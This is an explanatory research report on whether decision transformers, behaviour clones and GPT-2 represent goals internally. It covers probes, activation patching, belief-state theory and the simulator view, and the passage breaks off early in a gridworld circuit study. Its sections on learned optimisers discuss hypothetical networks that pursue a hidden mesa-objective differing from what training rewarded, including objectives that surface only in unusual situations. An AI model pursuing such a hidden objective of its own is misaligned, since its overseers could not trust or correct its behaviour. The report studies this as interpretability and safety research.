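# Goal-like representations in transformers that imitate reinforcement-learning agents and in language models such as GPT-2

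## The two kinds of model and what would count as a goal inside them

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes sequences, and the transformers discussed here predict how a sequence continues. The design is not specific to language, so the sequence can be text, as in the language models behind chatbots, or a record of what an agent saw and did in a game. In both cases, much of the data comes from goal-directed sources. People write to persuade or explain, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning (repeated attempts at a task, with a numerical reward for success) pursues whatever earned it reward. A network that predicts such behaviour well might represent the goal behind it internally. It might instead rely on shallower regularities, and good predictions alone are often not enough to tell which.

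### Next-token prediction and GPT-2

A language model converts each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that researchers now use for both kinds of model. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers added. Attention heads move information from the stream at one position to a later one. The other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. A last step turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

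Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer writes to the residual stream persists until another layer deletes it. A token that states a goal can therefore leave a trace in the stream even if no later computation uses it.

GPT-2 is the language model that Radford, Wu and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They trained four sizes, from 117 million parameters in 12 layers to about 1.5 billion in 48, and kept the name GPT-2 for the largest, though it now commonly covers all four. Each can take in 1,024 tokens at once. The model gives a text $x$ of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the probability

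$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

and training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really came next receive more probability. Every token in the text is a target in its turn. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement of the model, describes the training as simply predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of Internet text. That text, a collection called WebText, held slightly over 8 million documents. The team gathered them by following links that Reddit users had posted and that had earned at least three "karma" points from other users, and then removed all Wikipedia pages. Far larger models have long since overtaken GPT-2, but researchers still study it because its weights are public and the small versions run on ordinary computers.

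This training uses no reward, and nobody labels documents with their writers' purposes. Radford and colleagues nevertheless speculated that a language model with enough capacity would learn to infer the tasks that text demonstrates, because doing so improves prediction. For example, WebText contains sentences that quote a French phrase and then translate it, and a model that recognizes that a translation is under way will predict the second half better. Their behavioural evidence was that GPT-2 answered questions and did other language tasks without task-specific training. They did not look for a representation of the task inside the network.

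### Behaviour cloning and the decision transformer

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a network on an agent's behaviour. A researcher collects trajectories, each the record of one run, with the observation $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ at every step $t$. The network learns to predict each action from what came before it. Training does not use rewards, and the network reproduces whatever mix of skilled and clumsy behaviour the trajectories contain.

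Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, added one number to each step. This number, the return-to-go, is the sum of the rewards still to come in the run:

$$\hat{R}_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

A trajectory then becomes the sequence $\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots$, with three tokens per step. For training, each $\hat{R}_t$ is calculated after the run has ended by adding up the rewards from step $t$ onward. The network learns to predict $a_t$ from the sequence up to and including $s_t$. The loss, which training reduces, counts only errors in predicting actions.

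At run time the future reward is unknown, so the user sets the first return-to-go to the score the agent should reach, perhaps the highest possible one. The model produces an action, the environment returns a reward and a new observation, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before the next step. Chen and colleagues give the example of a graph in which each step earns a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal node. The training data are random walks. A walk that reached the goal from some node in three steps gives that node a return-to-go of −3, and a longer walk gives the same node a lower number. If the user asks for the highest return available at each node, the model picks moves that belonged to short walks, and it can join them into a shortest path that no single walk in the data followed from end to end.

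Their Key-to-Door experiment tests what the extra number contributes. An agent starts in a room with a key, crosses an empty room, and earns a reward at a door in the last room only if it picked up the key at the start. The training runs consisted of random actions, which succeed about 3% of the time. After training on 10,000 such runs, the decision transformer reached the door with the key in 94.6% of trials, compared with 1.6% for plain behaviour cloning. But a clone trained only on the successful runs scored 95.1%. In this task, conditioning on a high return worked about as well as discarding the failed runs, and the result gives no reason to suppose that the network deliberates about keys and doors. On Atari games, where the team used only 1% of a large dataset, discarding most of that sample worked badly. In Breakout the decision transformer scored 267.5 (on a scale where a professional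 player gets 100), against 28.5 for a clone of the best tenth of the data, so the model evidently learned something useful from mediocre runs as well.

When Chen and colleagues varied the return-to-go, the model's scores rose with the scores requested in every task. The two matched almost exactly in Pong, and in Seaquest the model could exceed the best run in its training data. But the return-to-go only sets a target score, without specifying how to reach it. In a room where the reward comes from touching a key, a high return-to-go amounts to "get the key" only because the network has learned from other tokens what earns points there. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* (2026), an essay on how to describe the goals of intelligent agents, pointed out that a decision transformer can act passably with no utility or reward function, and that it does not reliably pick the action most likely to bring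 about the outcome it is conditioned on.

### How far the networks are the same

The original decision transformer has nearly the same architecture as GPT-2. The code that Chen and colleagues released for their robot-control tasks loads a standard GPT-2 implementation and removes only the embeddings that mark each token's position, which it replaces with markers for time steps. According to a comment in the code, the vocabulary size does not matter because the model never handles words. Their Atari version uses minGPT, a compact reimplementation of GPT. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, also describes its decision transformer as building on the GPT-2 architecture. The original decision transformer reuses GPT-2's design but not the weights GPT-2 learned from text.

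Any difference in how the two kinds of model represent goals would therefore have to come from the data, the conditioning, or which predictions are included in the loss.

| | GPT-2 | Behaviour clone | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text | Trajectories | Trajectories with rewards |
| Input | Text tokens | Observations and actions | Returns-to-go, observations and actions |
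| Predictions that carry loss | Every token | Actions | Actions |
| Possible sources of a goal | Anything the text states or implies | Observations and earlier actions | Observations, earlier actions and the return-to-go |

GPT-2 has to predict descriptions of the world and statements of purpose as well as accounts of what people did, whereas a decision transformer never has to predict what the agent will see next or how much reward is likely (third row). The released code contains unused output layers for both of these predictions, which Chen and colleagues report were not needed for good performance. A decision transformer may still learn to model the agent's surroundings, but only as far as this helps it predict actions.

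The two kinds of model also differ in size, which further complicates comparison. The decision transformers in these studies often have one to three layers and are trained on tiny environments, while GPT-2 has at least twelve layers. No published experiment appears to have trained matched networks on trajectories and on text and then compared the goals inside them. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, which varied only the conditioning, Chen and colleagues trained the same network on Atari games with and without the return-to-go. The version with it did much better in Breakout (267.5 against 138.9), somewhat better in Pong, and about the same in Qbert and Seaquest. These scores don't show what either network represents.

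### Small agent simulators as stand-ins for language models

Interest in how these models work internally grew out of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI* (2023), part of a long list of open problems in that field, included the questions of whether agents learn internal representations of goals and whether they form plans. Nanda suggested applying the methods developed for language models to a decision transformer. He also suggested training a second network to copy the outputs of a reinforcement-learning agent, then looking for the same circuits in both. He guessed that the copy would have similar circuits but lack "vestigial organs", parts that had helped the original agent early in training but were no longer used. If so, a model that imitates an agent could be easier to understand than the agent,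 but studying it could also give a slightly misleading picture of the agent.

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom and Colognese (2023) studied decision transformers, which they saw as a middle ground between the toy arithmetic networks that researchers could already explain and the language models that they could not. They were partly motivated by an idea called retargeting the search, which is that if a network contains a process that searches for ways to reach a target, someone who can locate that target inside the network could rewrite that target. A target is easy to define in a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares.

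Joseph Bloom made the broader case in a second post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023), which proposed "agent simulators" as stand-ins for the systems people want to make safe. An agent simulator is a trajectory model, a network that predicts, and so can reproduce, the actions of the agents in its training data. Bloom noted that agent simulators and large language models are both transformers that train on next-token prediction, can handle several kinds of input, and allow fine-tuning after a first round of training, and that steering is an important part of using either. Agent simulators usually produce only actions, are much smaller, and have been deployed by few people, differences that Bloom counted as advantages for research. A task such as fetching a key to unlock a door needs many consistent choices in a row, and an experimenter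 can check each of them, which is hardly possible when a chatbot tries to start a business.

The list applies to GPT-2 only with some qualification. GPT-2 takes in only text, and a decision transformer predicts only one token in three. Bloom acknowledged that the return-to-go is another awkward difference. When a reader asked why it was not just another token, Bloom replied that it was, except that it predicts behaviour unusually well because it comes from the labelled outcome of the run. Ordinary text seldom opens with an accurate score of how it will turn out. Bloom therefore wanted to study a behaviour clone and a decision transformer side by side, and favoured dropping the return-to-go for later models that would receive a written instruction. The experiments in the two posts were early and, by Bloom's account, unfinished.

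### Four findings that could count as evidence of a goal

"The model has a goal" can mean several things, each of which requires different evidence. For example, suppose a room has a wall across the middle with two gaps in it, and a key and a ball are on the far side. A transformer has learned to predict the moves of recorded agents, some of which walked to the key and others to the ball. It now controls an agent that has taken a few steps on its way to the key.

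The easiest finding to establish is that **a goal can be decoded**, meaning that an observer who sees only the network's internal activations can tell, before the agent arrives, that it is heading for the key. What this shows depends on how the network got the goal. If the input contains an instruction such as "key" (a given goal), the observer may have found only a trace of that word in the residual stream. If the network had to work out the destination from the agent's earlier steps (an inferred goal), successful decoding is evidence of some computation, though perhaps not much, since a few steps to the left may be enough to reveal the destination.

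It takes more to show that **altering the goal redirects behaviour**. The researcher leaves the input unchanged and replaces the internal encoding of "key" with that of "ball". The agent should then walk to the ball, from various squares and with the objects in various places. If the edit only makes the agent turn left once, the researcher has found a variable for turning left. In the rest of this report, a "goal-like representation" is an internal variable that encodes an outcome and passes this test.

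A network can represent a goal without representing a plan. To show that **a plan is represented and used**, a researcher would have to find, for example, that the network already encodes "through the left gap" when the agent is several steps short of the wall, and that changing this encoding changes the agent's current move. An agent can reach the key without a plan by using a learned table that pairs each position and destination with a move, because no entry refers to any later square along the way. A network could also represent a plan without a goal. If it had memorised one route, it might encode the next few moves but have no separate variable for the key, so evidence of a plan is not automatically evidence of a goal.

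The most demanding claim is that the network **searches and compares candidate plans**. It would generate routes through the left and right gaps, estimate something like a length for each, and act on the comparison. Raising the internal estimate for the left route should then send the agent to the right. Rejected plans are hard to find because the agent never carries them out, so the researcher has no behaviour to match against the activations.

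### Probes and interventions

The usual tool for decoding is a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen variable from a network's activations. In the example, the researcher would run the transformer on many trajectories, save the activation vector $h_\ell$ at some layer $\ell$ each time, and label it "key" or "ball" according to where the agent ended up. A linear probe then fits weights $W$ and a bias $b$ so that

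$$\hat{y}=g(Wh_\ell+b)$$

gives the right label, where $g$ converts the result into a prediction. The transformer itself stays fixed throughout. If the probe does well on trajectories it has not seen, the activations contain information about the destination. If it does badly, either the information is missing or the probe is too simple to extract it.

A probe's success does not show that the transformer uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. A large classifier that receives the positions of the agent and the objects might also learn to calculate the destination itself, even if the transformer never does. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) credits Hewitt and Liang with raising this possibility in 2019 and Zhu and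 Rudzicz with confirming it a year later on information-theoretic grounds. It is one reason for keeping probes linear. Even a linear probe can detect features the network does not use, since leftover information can be easy to read, although Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records the common view that linear probes reveal features the network uses. And if the key always lay on the left in the recordings, a probe trained to detect "key" might instead detect "left".

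Causal interventions directly test whether a model uses a representation. The researcher changes an activation and observes the effect on the output. Ablation, the crudest form, replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, to see which behaviour gets worse. Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. It works best, as Nanda advises, with two inputs that are nearly identical but lead to different actions, because the comparison then excludes everything they share.

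Suppose the instruction is "key" in one run and "ball" in the other, and that the key calls for a left turn and the ball for a right turn. The researcher measures the score for "left" minus the score for "right". Say it is +4 in the key run and −4 in the ball run, and that copying one layer's activation from the key run into the ball run raises it from −4 to +3. Bloom used a measure of this kind, the share of the gap that the patch restores:

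$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{3-(-4)}{4-(-4)}=0.875$$

Most of the difference between the two runs passes through that activation. However, the calculation covers only a single turn. To show that the activation encodes a destination, the researcher would still have to let the agent keep walking and see where it ends up.

Changing the return-to-go in the input shows that the model responds to the number, much as a language model responds to a different prompt. It doesn't show what the network does with the number, so it isn't an intervention of this sort. Patching the number's effects inside the network is also harder than patching an observation. In a task with a single reward at the end, the same number appears at every time step, so the researcher has to change all the copies together to keep the input similar to the training data. Bloom ran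 into this problem, and also warned that patches can push a network into internal states that no real input would produce. An agent that only performs badly after a patch may be reacting to the damage, so walking directly to the ball is much better evidence than failing to reach the key.

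## Theory: when predicting actions or text calls for representing a goal

Training pushes a network's predictions towards the best ones its data allow. In simple cases, we can work out those predictions before examining any network, and so see when representing a hidden goal would make predictions better.

### The ideal predictor

Both kinds of model usually train on log loss when they choose among tokens or discrete moves. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. On average, nothing scores better than giving each outcome its true probability in light of the history. Suppose that the recorded agents pursue goals $g$ that the model cannot see, and let $h_t$ stand for everything recorded up to the moment of action $a_t$. The true probability is then

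$$p(a_t\mid h_t)=\sum_{g} p(g\mid h_t)\,p(a_t\mid g,h_t)$$

The second factor is the chance that an agent with goal $g$ would take this action here. The first is the chance that the agent has that goal, given what it has done so far, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

$$p(g\mid h_t)\;\propto\; p(g)\prod_{i<t} p(a_i\mid g,h_i)$$

Each past action raises the probability of the goals that made it likely. The formula leaves out the environment's responses, which doesn't change the result as long as they don't depend on the goal. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) uses the same sum for a learner that imitates an expert who can see something the learner can't.

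Recorded agents might move along a long corridor with a goal at each end, half of them trying to reach the left end and half the right. At every move, an agent steps towards its goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. Before the first move, the chance of a step right is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50. One step right raises the probability that the agent's goal is on the right to 0.9, so the chance of another step right is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second step right raises the probability of that goal to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and the chance of a third to about 0.89. This chance can never exceed 0.9, because even agents with the right-hand goal step right with probability only 0.9.

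| Moves so far | Probability that the goal is on the right | Predicted chance of a step right | Bits saved by knowing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Right | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Right, right | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Right, left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The last column compares the ideal predictor with an observer who knows the goal. For that observer, each move has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of a 0.9 to 0.1 choice. The ideal predictor has 1 bit of uncertainty on the first move and 0.68 bits on the second, so knowing the goal reduces uncertainty by about 0.53 bits on the first move and 0.21 bits on the second. Over a whole run, the total reduction averages less than one bit, because a choice between two equally likely goals contains only one bit of information.

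Inferring the goal from the agent's past moves reduces the loss by much more than that. A predictor that ignored those moves would lose one bit per step, or 20 bits over 20 steps, while the ideal predictor would lose at most about 10.4. Training on such recordings therefore strongly rewards a network for using the agent's past behaviour, but stating the goal explicitly would add little after the first few moves.

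### Why a count of past moves predicts equally well

The formula specifies what the network should output, and leaves open how the network computes it. In the corridor there is an easy shortcut. Let $d$ be the number of steps right minus the number of steps left. Each step right multiplies the odds of the right-hand goal by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so after any history the odds are $9^d$, and

$$p(\text{right}\mid h_t)=\frac{0.9\cdot 9^{d}+0.1}{9^{d}+1}$$

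A network can predict perfectly by keeping a running tally of moves and applying this curve to it, without any variable that represents the end of a corridor. The recordings also couldn't establish that the agents had goals, because an agent with no destination would produce the same statistics if it became more likely to step right the more it had done so, following the same curve.

Separating a goal from a habit requires evidence beyond these recordings, which a researcher could get, for example, by changing the layout. Suppose the right-hand goal is a lamp. After the agent has taken two steps towards it, the researcher extends the corridor and puts the agent down on the far side of the lamp. A network that has inferred "lamp" should now predict a step left, and one that has kept a tally should predict another step right. But if the network was trained only in the plain corridor, nothing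 in its training would favour either answer, so its response would show more about how it happens to generalise than about what the task required. If the training recordings came from many layouts, with the lamp sometimes on the left and sometimes behind a wall, the tally would fail during training and a variable for the destination would reduce the loss. The theoretical case for an inferred goal therefore depends on variety in the surroundings as well as in the goals.

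The other way is to edit the network's activations. In the plain corridor, even this is ambiguous, because reversing a tally's sign turns the agent around just as replacing "lamp" with the other goal would. But a tally can't explain an edit that makes the agent step left from one side of the lamp and right from the other.

### When the network does not have to infer a goal

The sum over goals reduces to a single term when the history leaves only one goal possible, as it does in a lot of training data.

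If every recorded agent wanted the key, $p(g\mid h_t)$ equals 1 for the key throughout. The network needs to learn only which move leads to the key from each position, and the goal can remain implicit in its weights. It doesn't need an internal variable that distinguishes the key from other goals, and a probe would have no second class to learn from. Such a network might pursue the key very reliably without containing a goal representation that a researcher could edit. Its behaviour also leaves open what the goal is. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward, and only a maze with blue doors would show which one the agent pursues. The same ambiguity applies to a network trained to imitate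 that agent.

The current observation can also reveal the goal, for instance if each room contains only one object and the agents always walk to it. The network then has to perceive the object and find a way there, but the agent's past moves add no information about where it is going. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) notes that rich observations often identify the task in this way.

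Finally, the input may already specify the goal, as the instruction "key" does. Whether a return-to-go also does this depends on the rewards. If only the key scores, a return-to-go of one point identifies the key as the goal. If the key and the ball are each worth one point, the decision transformer must still infer from earlier moves which object the agent is after.

Ortega and colleagues describe a further complication of conditioning on a return. A high return in the recordings is partly evidence about the circumstances of the run. Suppose most high-scoring agents got through a door that happened to be unlocked. A user who asks for a high score gives the network the same number, so its best prediction is the behaviour of an agent facing an unlocked door, but the request doesn't unlock the door. The return-to-go can thus change the network's implicit estimate of the situation as well as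 its target.

### Belief states in the residual stream

The goal probabilities in the corridor are a simple example of a belief state, a set of probabilities for things the observer can't see. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, offer a theory of when transformers contain such states. They treat the training data as the output of a hidden Markov model, which moves among hidden states and emits a token with each move. If the row vector $\eta$ holds the current probability of each hidden state, then a new token $x$ changes it to

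$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, starting in one state, emits $x$ and moves to a given next state, which may be the same one. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. In the corridor the hidden states are the two goals, and the process never switches between them. For a step right, $T^{(x)}$ has 0.1 and 0.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a belief of (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.05, 0.45)/0.5 = (0.1, 0.9), as before.

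Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on processes for which they could calculate the correct belief after every input, then fitted a linear map from the activations to those beliefs. For a process with three hidden states and three tokens, the theory predicts that the beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. The linear map recovered this fractal from the 64-dimensional residual stream. It also worked on held-out inputs, and the pattern disappeared when they shuffled the pairing of beliefs and inputs.

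Their other main experiment is more relevant to goals. It used a process with 36 possible belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95) and matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (0.31). The network had evidently kept distinctions that did not yet affect its predictions. Shai and colleagues explain that such a distinction may affect a later token, so a predictor that discarded it would eventually do worse. Similarly, an agent in a passage that leads to both the key and the ball will take the same next step whichever one is its goal, but the goal will matter when it reaches the fork.

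This argument is less certain for transformers, because the theorem behind it concerns recurrent networks, which must carry everything they will need in a fixed internal state. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens when the agent reaches the fork, so it needn't have worked out the goal in the passage. In the experiment with 36 belief states, the researchers found the full pattern only when they combined all the layers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) summarises the finding as showing that a transformer that minimises next-token loss must represent the probabilities of all possible futures, but the original paper offers this as a hypothesis that its results support. The original paper also cites a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so a linear code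 seems to be something training tends to produce rather than a logical necessity. The processes had only three to five hidden states, and the team decoded beliefs without altering them.

A goal is usually one of several hidden variables, and other experiments have tested how a transformer arranges them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent processes into single tokens and trained a small GPT-2-style network on them. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only 10. During training, the number of dimensions the network's activations occupied fell to about 10, with each process in its own subspace at right angles to the others. Networks tended to use this arrangement early in training even when dependencies between the processes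 made it less accurate. If goals behaved like these processes, a researcher might be able to edit a goal without changing the rest of the network's state.

Goals don't fit the pattern neatly, however. An agent that turns left may want the key and believe it is on the left, or want the ball and believe that is on the left. Given the turn, which goal is likely depends on which belief is likely, and representing the two separately would lose this dependence. The theory would then predict a compromise, perhaps with a goal variable that is separate early in training and more entangled with beliefs later.

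### Aims as hidden variables in text

The same formula applies to text if $g$ becomes a larger bundle of hidden variables $z$:

$$p(s_t\mid s_{<t})=\sum_{z}p(z\mid s_{<t})\,p(s_t\mid z,s_{<t})$$

The bundle includes the topic, the genre, what the writer knows, the writer's mood and aims, and the aims of anyone in the story. These aims can conflict. For example, a villain's plan may fail because the author wants a satisfying ending, so the most probable continuation often differs from the one that would serve the character's goal.

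Most tokens in text depend very little on a goal, whereas every move in the corridor depends on one. After "she walked to", the word "the" is likely whether she wants the key or the ball. Her goal does affect the noun that follows, but an earlier sentence may already have stated that goal. Suppose an unstated goal affects one token in fifty, and knowing it reduces the loss on that token by 0.53 bits, as much as on the first move in the corridor. The average loss would then fall by about 0.01 bits per token. Over a huge body of text, inferring the goal could still be worth learning, but a small network would probably gain more by first improving its grammar and its knowledge of common phrases. The theory therefore gives a stronger reason to expect representations of inferred goals in a network that imitates agents with varied goals than in GPT-2, and a stronger reason in a large language model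 than in a small one.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the fullest case that language models represent aims. In its account, a writer with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces the text. A model that sees only the text can predict it better by inferring these causes. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence the text the models produce. He doesn't claim that the model is itself an agent with those beliefs and desires.

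Andreas illustrates the claims with a toy encyclopedia. One group of authors believes a set of statements A, a second believes a different set B, and a third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a recurrent network on 10,000 short articles without author labels. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average state for A-type articles, 89% of its output was A-type. The network had learned that each article has one author, even though the encyclopedia contradicts itself.

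The hidden variable in that example is a belief. Andreas's examples from more realistic models come closer to aims, but the evidence is weaker. In one example, Alec Radford and two co-authors trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable. The neuron predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value controlled the tone of generated reviews. Wanting to praise a product is an aim of sorts, but it is much easier to learn than a purpose that shows up in a few sentences, because it affects words throughout a review. For higher-level goals, Andreas relies on a test of truthfulness. Models gave truthful answers about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor who wanted to be accurate, and less than 20% when the prompt was full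 of conspiracy theories. But changing a prompt, like changing a return-to-go, doesn't test what the network represents internally.

### Simulating an agent without sharing its goal

A network that represents a character's goal need not have that goal itself. This distinction is central to the simulator view, which became influential among AI safety researchers in 2022. It compares a language model to the laws of physics, which determine what a student does in an exam without having the student's goal of passing. In the same way, a predictor could produce the behaviour of agents with any goals, including agents with opposed goals in the same scene and agents who are bad at pursuing their goals.

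The argument starts from how the network is trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards actions for their consequences, whereas next-token training compares each prediction with existing text that the prediction cannot change. The network is therefore not rewarded for making the world, or its own input, easier to predict. (It can still gain from preparing for later tokens in the same text, which a later section examines.) The text also records people with incompatible purposes, along with dates and tables that serve nobody's purpose in particular, so no single objective would summarise it well. Adding the hypothesis that a role-player with its own goal lies behind the characters would explain nothing that the prediction objective doesn't already explain.

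This argument is strongest for web text. For trajectory models, its strength depends on which agents produced the recordings. If some agents sought the key and others the ball, the clone can switch between imitating them as the history changes. If every recording came from one agent that always sought the key, the clone has no other agent to imitate. The network could still be described as merely simulating a key-seeker, but the distinction then has few practical consequences, at least in situations like those in the recordings. Proponents of the simulator view have left open how much of the contrast with reinforcement learning holds when the recordings come from a single agent. Critics add that a simulated agent can do as much harm as any other if someone connects its outputs to the world.

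### What happens when the model acts

The distinction is harder to maintain when the model's own predictions control the agent. Suppose the ideal corridor predictor chooses each step by sampling from its predicted probabilities. The first step is equally likely to go left or right. If it goes right, that step becomes part of the history, which raises the probability of the right-hand goal to 0.9 and the probability of another step right to 0.82. Soon the agent is usually walking steadily towards one end, even though it started without a destination and was never given one. Its trajectories have exactly the same statistics as the recorded ones.

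Ortega and colleagues call this kind of mistake a self-delusion. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and a recorded expert always knows which to open. A model of the expert that doesn't know where the prize is picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, because the expert in the recordings always chose correctly. The correct probability is still one half. To avoid the mistake, the model should treat its own actions as interventions, which give no evidence about the hidden task (here, where the prize is), and update only on how the environment responds.

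In an experiment by Swamy and colleagues, a learner chooses among five levers, only one of which is correct, and receives noisy feedback after each pull. In some settings, a learner that made the mistake of treating its own past choices as the expert's kept pulling whichever lever it had tried first, and was right only one time in five even after 2,000 pulls. A small change in the noise could determine whether the learner got stuck like this or succeeded. Poor training didn't cause the failure, because they calculated the sum over possible levers directly. Consistent behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a goal, because an agent that keeps turning right may be pursuing a goal it inferred from someone else or may just be repeating its own first move.

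In language models too, a temporary goal or belief can arise from sampling. Andreas imagines a model that is partway through a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas have some property, and happens to sample "sentient" as the next word. The words that follow have to suit an author who believes rutabagas are sentient, although nothing before "sentient" committed the model to such an author.

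### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues consider a more lasting kind of goal. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is such a search over network weights. If the trained network is also an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective could differ from what training rewarded, as long as the two led to similar outputs on the training data.

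Their main argument is that search pays off in varied environments. Suppose there are $N$ situations, each of which needs a different policy, and a training budget $P$. Giving the network the ability to do $x$ bits of search when it runs costs $f(x)$ of that budget, and training spreads the rest over the $N$ situations. The best choice is

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 50 of them. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 100 bits of preparation for each, while one that uses all of $P$ for search gets only 20 bits of search in each. With 1,000 situations, the network without search gets 1 bit for each, while the one with search still gets 20. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its conclusion assumes that search works equally well in every situation.

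The paper gives two further reasons why a network might learn to search. A short program that can solve any maze may be simpler than a list of all the turns in one long maze, and training tends to favour simple solutions. A network that has to predict people, who often plan, may also develop planning machinery that it could then use for other purposes. Both reasons apply in principle to GPT-2's training data, and the first also applies to a trajectory model trained on many mazes, but neither makes search likely in a small network that sees only one gridworld. The paper deals mainly with reinforcement learning and expects the phenomenon chiefly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. It notes in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

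A network can also search without having a lasting objective. It might infer that a recorded agent's goal is to reach the key, search for a route, and predict the first step. During that prediction it fits the definition of an optimiser, but its objective is that of the agent it is imitating and would change with the next recording. The worrying version of the hypothesis requires an objective that stays the same across contexts, and the argument from varied environments doesn't by itself show that a network would have one.

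### Why search is hard to identify

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) accept that search may be important but doubt that anyone knows what it would look like inside a network. A chess program that lists moves and scores the results is clearly searching. Human players often rule out most moves without listing them, for example by spotting a threat that every good plan must deal with. A network that worked this way might contain no representation of the rejected moves for a researcher to find. The target of its search could also take an unfamiliar form, since the network might break its task into subproblems with their own targets.

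The paper also gives reasons to doubt that a transformer searches in a single forward pass. Its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Each layer also has its own weights, so the network would have to learn a procedure for evaluating positions separately in each layer that uses it. A language model can partly get around the limit on steps by writing out candidate plans and comparing them, but a trajectory model that outputs only moves can't do this.

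A definition of search broad enough to cover halving a list of options, improving one option bit by bit, and generating many options at random gives an experimenter little to look for, because these methods have so little in common. Some procedures that meet the broader definition also have no consistent overall objective, so finding search in a network might still not reveal what the network is searching for. Looking for one component at a time, such as a score attached to a candidate move, may be more practical.

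| Position | Expected in GPT-2 | Expected in a trajectory model |
|---|---|---|
| Language models infer writers' aims | Partial variables for aims that affect many words; editing them changes the text | By extension, a variable for the destination if the recorded agents' goals varied and were hidden |
| Predictors simulate agents | Several temporary goals, set by the prompt | Goals that change with the history, or one fixed goal if all the agents shared it |
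| Training may select an optimiser | Perhaps search, favoured by varied text and hindered by limited depth | Search more likely after training on many mazes than on one |
| Search is hard to define | Possibly no list of candidate plans, even when the text describes a plan | Possibly good routes with no separate target to edit |

The simulator and optimiser positions imply different patterns in a network's errors. If a network only simulates, its errors should not consistently favour one outcome across contexts in which the characters want opposite things. An objective of the network's own should bias its predictions in the same direction whichever character or agent it is predicting. A researcher could look for this bias by comparing many predictions with what recorded agents or writers did. But the comparison would miss a bias too small to distinguish from ordinary prediction errors, and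 it might miss an objective that affects behaviour only in unusual situations.

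## Circuit studies of small decision transformers and a Minecraft agent

A network that imitates agents with one fixed goal can leave that goal implicit in its weights. The decision transformer that Joseph Bloom analyzed in early 2023 appears to do this, and parts of its mechanism are simple enough to check by hand.

### A one-layer model among moving obstacles

For *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom used a gridworld called Dynamic Obstacles, in which an agent crosses a small board to reach a green square in the corner while balls move around at random. The agent scores 1 point for reaching the square, minus a deduction for the time taken. It loses 1 point if it walks into a ball or a wall, which also ends the run, and scores 0 if it survives until time runs out without reaching the square. At each step the agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares and can go forward, turn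 left or turn right.

The recordings came from an agent learning the task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Bloom saved its runs during training, so they included early crashes as well as later successes. A decision transformer needs this mixture to learn what runs with different returns look like.

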